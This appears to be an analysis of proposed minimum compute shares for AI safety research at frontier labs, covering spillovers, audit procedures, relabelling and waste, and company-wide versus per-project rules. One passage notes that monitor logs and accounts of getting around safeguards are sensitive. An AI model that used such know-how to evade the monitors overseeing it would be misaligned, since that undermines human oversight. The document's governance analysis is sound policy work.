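effective capability research = (1 − *s*) + *us*

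The value of *v* can be negative, because some safety properties get worse as models become more capable. The table uses invented values of *v* for a company with 100 units of research compute that doubles its safety share from 6% to 12%.

| Effect of one unit of capability research on safety (*v*) | Effective safety work at 6% | Effective safety work at 12% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a little (0.05) | 10.7 units | 16.4 units | +53% |
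| None (0) | 6 units | 12 units | +100% |
| Harms a little (−0.02) | 4.1 units | 10.2 units | +149% |

The company reports the same two shares in every row, but the increase is worth almost three times as much in the last row as in the first. The increase also reduces effective capability research, by 6.4% without spillovers and by 5% if *u* is 0.2, the value in Gan's model.

Spillovers also give a company a reason to favour safety work that advances capability. If it moves six units from capability research to a monitor with no use outside safety, it loses six units of capability research. If it moves them to a training method with a *u* of 0.8, it loses only 1.2. Both choices raise its safety share by six points, so a company that wanted to raise that share while losing the least capability research would pick the training method, even if the monitor prevented more harm. Anthropic's practice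 of counting evenly mixed work as capability research would not stop the company from counting the method as safety work, because the method still advances safety slightly more than capability.

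## Proposed minimum shares for safety and how they would be checked

Researchers have proposed that AI developers devote a minimum share of their resources to safety, ranging from 5% to a third. Their arguments support doing more safety work than companies do now, but give little reason to choose one number over another. A legal minimum would give developers even more reason to favor safety work that also advances capability, or to relabel capability research as safety. An audit could probably catch large violations, but a company could meet an overall minimum and still neglect its most dangerous project.

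### The numbers and the arguments for them

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and listed many unsolved problems. These points are evidence that safety is neglected, but they would support a minimum of 10% or 50% equally well. They also described a third as comparable to what companies spend on capability, which reflects a principle of rough balance rather than an estimate of how much work the problems need.

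The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies use at least 70% of their total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The group is confident that strong limits make sense by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, the group recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

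The group starts by asking what companies should do with their chips if they must do less capability research. Serving customers brings in revenue, and some safety research needs a lot of compute, so both are sensible uses. But the group offers 70% for customers and 25% for safety only as examples. Most of the slowdown comes from limiting capability research to 5%. Giving customers 90% and safety 5% would slow capability research at least as much, so the case for a slowdown does not determine how to divide the other 95%.

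A proposal on an online forum would set the minimum at 25% once AI systems reach a certain level of capability, based on a comparison with the cost of nuclear power plants. The comparison is good evidence that an industry can afford such a share, but weaker evidence that 25% is the right figure for AI. Regulators set the level of reliability a nuclear plant must meet, engineers know roughly how to meet it, and the cost depends on what that takes. The same is true in aviation, where, according to the AI Futures Project, American regulators allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, whatever that costs the manufacturer. Nobody knows what it would cost to make an advanced AI system that reliable, so a share that is enough for a reactor could be far too little for AI, or more than researchers could use.

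Dean and Larsen's two examples illustrate what a company might publish about its compute use, and their numbers are not a recommended minimum. Capability research falls from 66% of compute in the first example to 20% in the second, where customers receive 51%. The 66% consists of 64% used directly for capability research and 2% for customer use that the company trains on. Safety research might be only a small part of the remainder in the first example, since filters that check for misuse take 4%, idle chips account for 7%, and all research without significant capability benefits takes 4%.

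In the second example, 29% remains after capability research and customers. If the filters grew in proportion to customer use, they would need about 10%. With idle chips still at 7%, about 12% would be left, three times as much as before, for safety research and anything else that does not advance capability.

The proposed minimums are shares of different totals, so the table below applies them to Anthropic's $8.95 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026. It counts the estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use as research compute. The one-third share proposed by Bengio and colleagues also covers salaries, which the table leaves out.

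| Rule | Safety compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of research compute, Anthropic's figure for one week in July | $0.36 billion | 4% |
| 5% of all compute | $0.45 billion | 5% |
| A third of research compute | $1.98 billion | 22% |
| 25% of all compute | $2.24 billion | 25% |
| A third of research compute, if customers received 70% of all compute | $0.90 billion | 10% |

A minimum of 5% would require only slightly more than Anthropic may already do, while 25% would require about six times as much. A minimum of a third of the research budget would demand more of a company that mostly does research than of one that mostly serves customers. A company could therefore meet it with less safety compute by moving compute from research to serving customers, though this would also slow its capability research.

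A sixfold increase in safety compute would produce less than six times as much safety knowledge. In the formula from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab that raises its safety share from 5% to 25% learns about 62% faster. Under the AI Futures Project's two minimums, most companies would also have to take the extra safety compute from capability research. In Gan's baseline, each chip moved to safety reduces hazard more when it comes from capability research.

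Capability research can keep growing even when its share of compute is capped. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's has, and it cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of that compute, capability research will be back to its original amount of compute in about ten months. After a cut to 5%, it would take about 22 months. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the minimums. The group also concedes that most of the extra time gained from a constant share comes while systems are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the systems could help with alignment research.

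### Conditions instead of percentages

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and talent out of that research. Those resources could go to customers and new applications, to making AI models safer, or to helping society withstand the harm the models might do.

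This costs little if the danger never arrives, whereas a fixed minimum costs the same every year, however dangerous the year is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include low cost if the danger never arrives among their five tests for any intervention. They also want policies to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A legal minimum that binds every company does this better than a voluntary one.

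Like any threshold, conditional reallocation may suddenly require more safety work than a company's staff can do. A small permanent minimum could support a safety team that the company could expand later, much like the reserve of methods that Dung and Mai recommend. The two approaches are compatible, and IFP's list of preparations allows for both.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute. The code sets no numerical minimum. Its requirement is broader than a compute minimum, because a company could not meet it by reserving chips for a safety team that had too few people to use them and no access to the newest model. The level of resources considered appropriate can also rise with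 the danger.

But the word "appropriate" gives a regulator little to enforce. Suppose a company assigns 2% of its research compute to safety and says this is appropriate. An official who disagrees has to show what more safety compute would have achieved, which is difficult even for the company's own researchers. Under a 5% minimum, the official would only have to show that the company's share is below 5%, though someone would still have to verify the 2% figure.

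### How an audit would work

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce such a number and have it checked. Under their procedure, the company first logs everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of work, the type of chip and the time. For research, the company also records the job's owner, code and data, any agents the job started, and the agent that started it, if there was one. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of this feeds back into training. It also keeps the conversations unless an agreement with the customer forbids it.

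The company then has to add up hours on different chips, so it converts them all to one unit, such as Nvidia H100-equivalent hours. The conversion can change the result a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 400,000 hours on old chips and capability researchers use 600,000 hours on new ones. Safety's share is 40% if every hour counts equally, but only 18% if an hour on a new chip counts as three on an old one. A company that gave its safety teams its oldest hardware would prefer to count every hour equally, so Dean and Larsen would make it publish its conversion ratios.

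Next, AI systems and people sort the work into capability and non-capability. Anything that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and using AI internally to help with either. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because machines were broken, kept as spares, or in new racks not yet in use. Without this estimate, it could hide a training run by reporting the chips as unused.

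The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that an independent auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The auditor verifies the report.

The sample is a good way to detect capability research that has been counted in the non-capability category. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 55%, but a company that did this in every fortnightly report for a year would almost certainly have to describe at least one of the capability projects. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise capability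 research.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures. They expect this to make executives check their figures more carefully, because a chief executive who signs the report will not want to discover that it was false. Fist and colleagues instead want companies to share most information about progress in AI research voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the principles that models follow. The share of resources a company spends on safety could belong to either category.

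### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around a limit. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even against a company under significant pressure to cheat. The 6% estimate therefore assumes much closer auditing than the four steps above. It also depends on how well auditors handle companies that use someone else's compute or misclassify capability research, two loopholes that particularly worry Dean and Larsen. A company can do either without intending to deceive.

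A 6% error matters more when the allowance is small. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. That is still far below 66%, so the audit could confirm a large cut. Under the AI Futures Project's limit of 5%, the same error would let a company use 11%, more than twice its allowance. Under Gan's square-root relation between compute and research speed, that company's research would be about 48% faster than the limit was meant to allow.

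An error of 6 percentage points would also make a 5% safety minimum nearly impossible to enforce, because a company that did no safety research could appear to comply. A 25% minimum could still be enforced. If the error were instead 6% of the reported figure, so that a reported 20% might mean 21.2%, it would matter little.

Auditors also need access that a company cannot withdraw. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary. The reader said a company could therefore cooperate while the findings were harmless and restrict access once an audit could constrain training. Another reader replied that giving examiners a legal right to enter had solved this problem in banking.

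Readers also disputed whether the government could impose compute minimums. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. One reader objected that no existing federal law explicitly mentions compute allocation, and estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. Even if four to six years is too pessimistic, a minimum that depends on legislation could easily come too late for the systems it was meant to cover.

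### Relabelling, spillovers and waste

The most obvious way to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could tell the two apart, because companies know more than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of both. It suggests making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety compute. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would then pay for the whole discovery and have to share it with every competitor. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

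However, a company will not want to run safety experiments on its real training code if publication would let competitors read it, and experiments on an older or simpler system may reveal less about the models that matter. The group would therefore let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capability work, and raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research.

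Some of the most useful safety work is hard to publish. Monitor logs may contain trade secrets, and a detailed account of how researchers got around a safeguard would help attackers do the same. Unless auditors allowed exceptions, a company might have to fit this work into the 5% left for capability research, where it would compete with the company's main source of progress.

Spillovers can weaken a minimum even if everyone is honest. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research using 25% of compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5% directly on capability research. This spillover is a fifth of the safety work, the same ratio as in Gan's model, and doubles effective capability research from 5% to 10%. If companies filled the quota with methods that advanced capability four fifths as much as ordinary capability research, effective capability research would total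 25%, and the slowdown would be smaller than in Dean and Larsen's example.

Dean and Larsen handle spillovers by classifying all mixed work as capability. This protects the limit but discourages useful research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would count fully against a company's capability allowance, so a company close to its limit might drop a promising alignment method because it also made the model more helpful. The AI Futures Project mentions another option: auditors could let companies keep safety research secret, estimate how much that research would improve their best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This would be fairer to mixed research, but auditors would have to make the kind of judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

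A company could also comply honestly but waste the compute. It could run the same monitor twice, or train large models for experiments that needed only small ones. Human teams whose compute rose sixfold in a year might leave much of it unused or use it badly, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did with their budgets. A gradual increase would reduce the waste. The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups, which often have more ideas than they have compute to test. But a quarter of OpenAI's compute would be about 425,000 H100-equivalents, and outside groups probably could not use that many soon.

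Some waste may be acceptable, because a chip running a pointless safety experiment is not training a stronger model. This is a reasonable argument for limiting capability research but a poor one for a safety minimum, since using the chip to serve customers would also keep it from training a stronger model and would be more useful.

Others worry that an American minimum would help China catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A company that gives up half of its research compute therefore loses much less than half of its progress. The AI Futures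 Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Both estimates suggest that American companies could accept a temporary minimum without losing their lead, but neither supports one that lasts many years without an international agreement.

### A minimum for the company or for each project

All the shares above apply to a whole company, so even a perfect audit of them would not show how it divided safety work among its models. Dean and Larsen's log would let an auditor add up the monitoring for each model, because each monitoring entry points to the work it monitors. Research entries list code and data instead of a model, so the auditor could not divide safety research in the same way.

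Amodei's proposals for a federal law would apply to each project separately, so a company could not make up for a badly tested coding agent by spending more on its chatbot. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any model that was too dangerous.

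In the three-project example from the section on portfolio theory, a company-wide minimum of 20 units would let the company spend it all on C, the safest project, and leave a total hazard of 0.121. If the law instead capped each project's hazard at 0.02, the company would have to spend 13.9 units on A and 6.9 on B, 20.8 in total, and the total hazard would fall to 0.05.

A rule for each project doesn't reward safety work beyond the limit. The company could also meet the limit with 6.9 units of work on A and 13.9 units of shared work, which is half as strong as work on a single project but protects all three. This uses the same 20.8 units and lowers the total hazard to 0.045, because it also halves the hazard of C. But C already met the limit, so the law gives the company no reason to prefer the shared work. Nor does it reward research that would protect next year's models. The AI Futures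 Project sees the same problem in its own preferred rule, a limit of perhaps 1% a month on each company's risk. That rule might keep risk low in the near term but do too little for long-term safety research.

Companies can also evade a project rule that applies only to training runs above a certain size by splitting one run into several smaller ones. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud computing providers could probably detect this. Splitting a run doesn't help a company evade a company-wide minimum share, because the smaller runs add up to the same total.

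Risk assessments are easier to game than chip counts. Zvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't easily get around, and notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own scaling policy. The AI Futures Project adds that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a compute minimum applies to everyone equally.

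A law could therefore set a minimum only for the work that project rules neglect. Companies would have to use a modest share of their compute for published research that could protect many models, and separately show that each dangerous model had passed its tests. Testing would not count towards the minimum, so a company could not meet it by moving chips from research to testing its next release. The company would still need enough staff for both research and testing.
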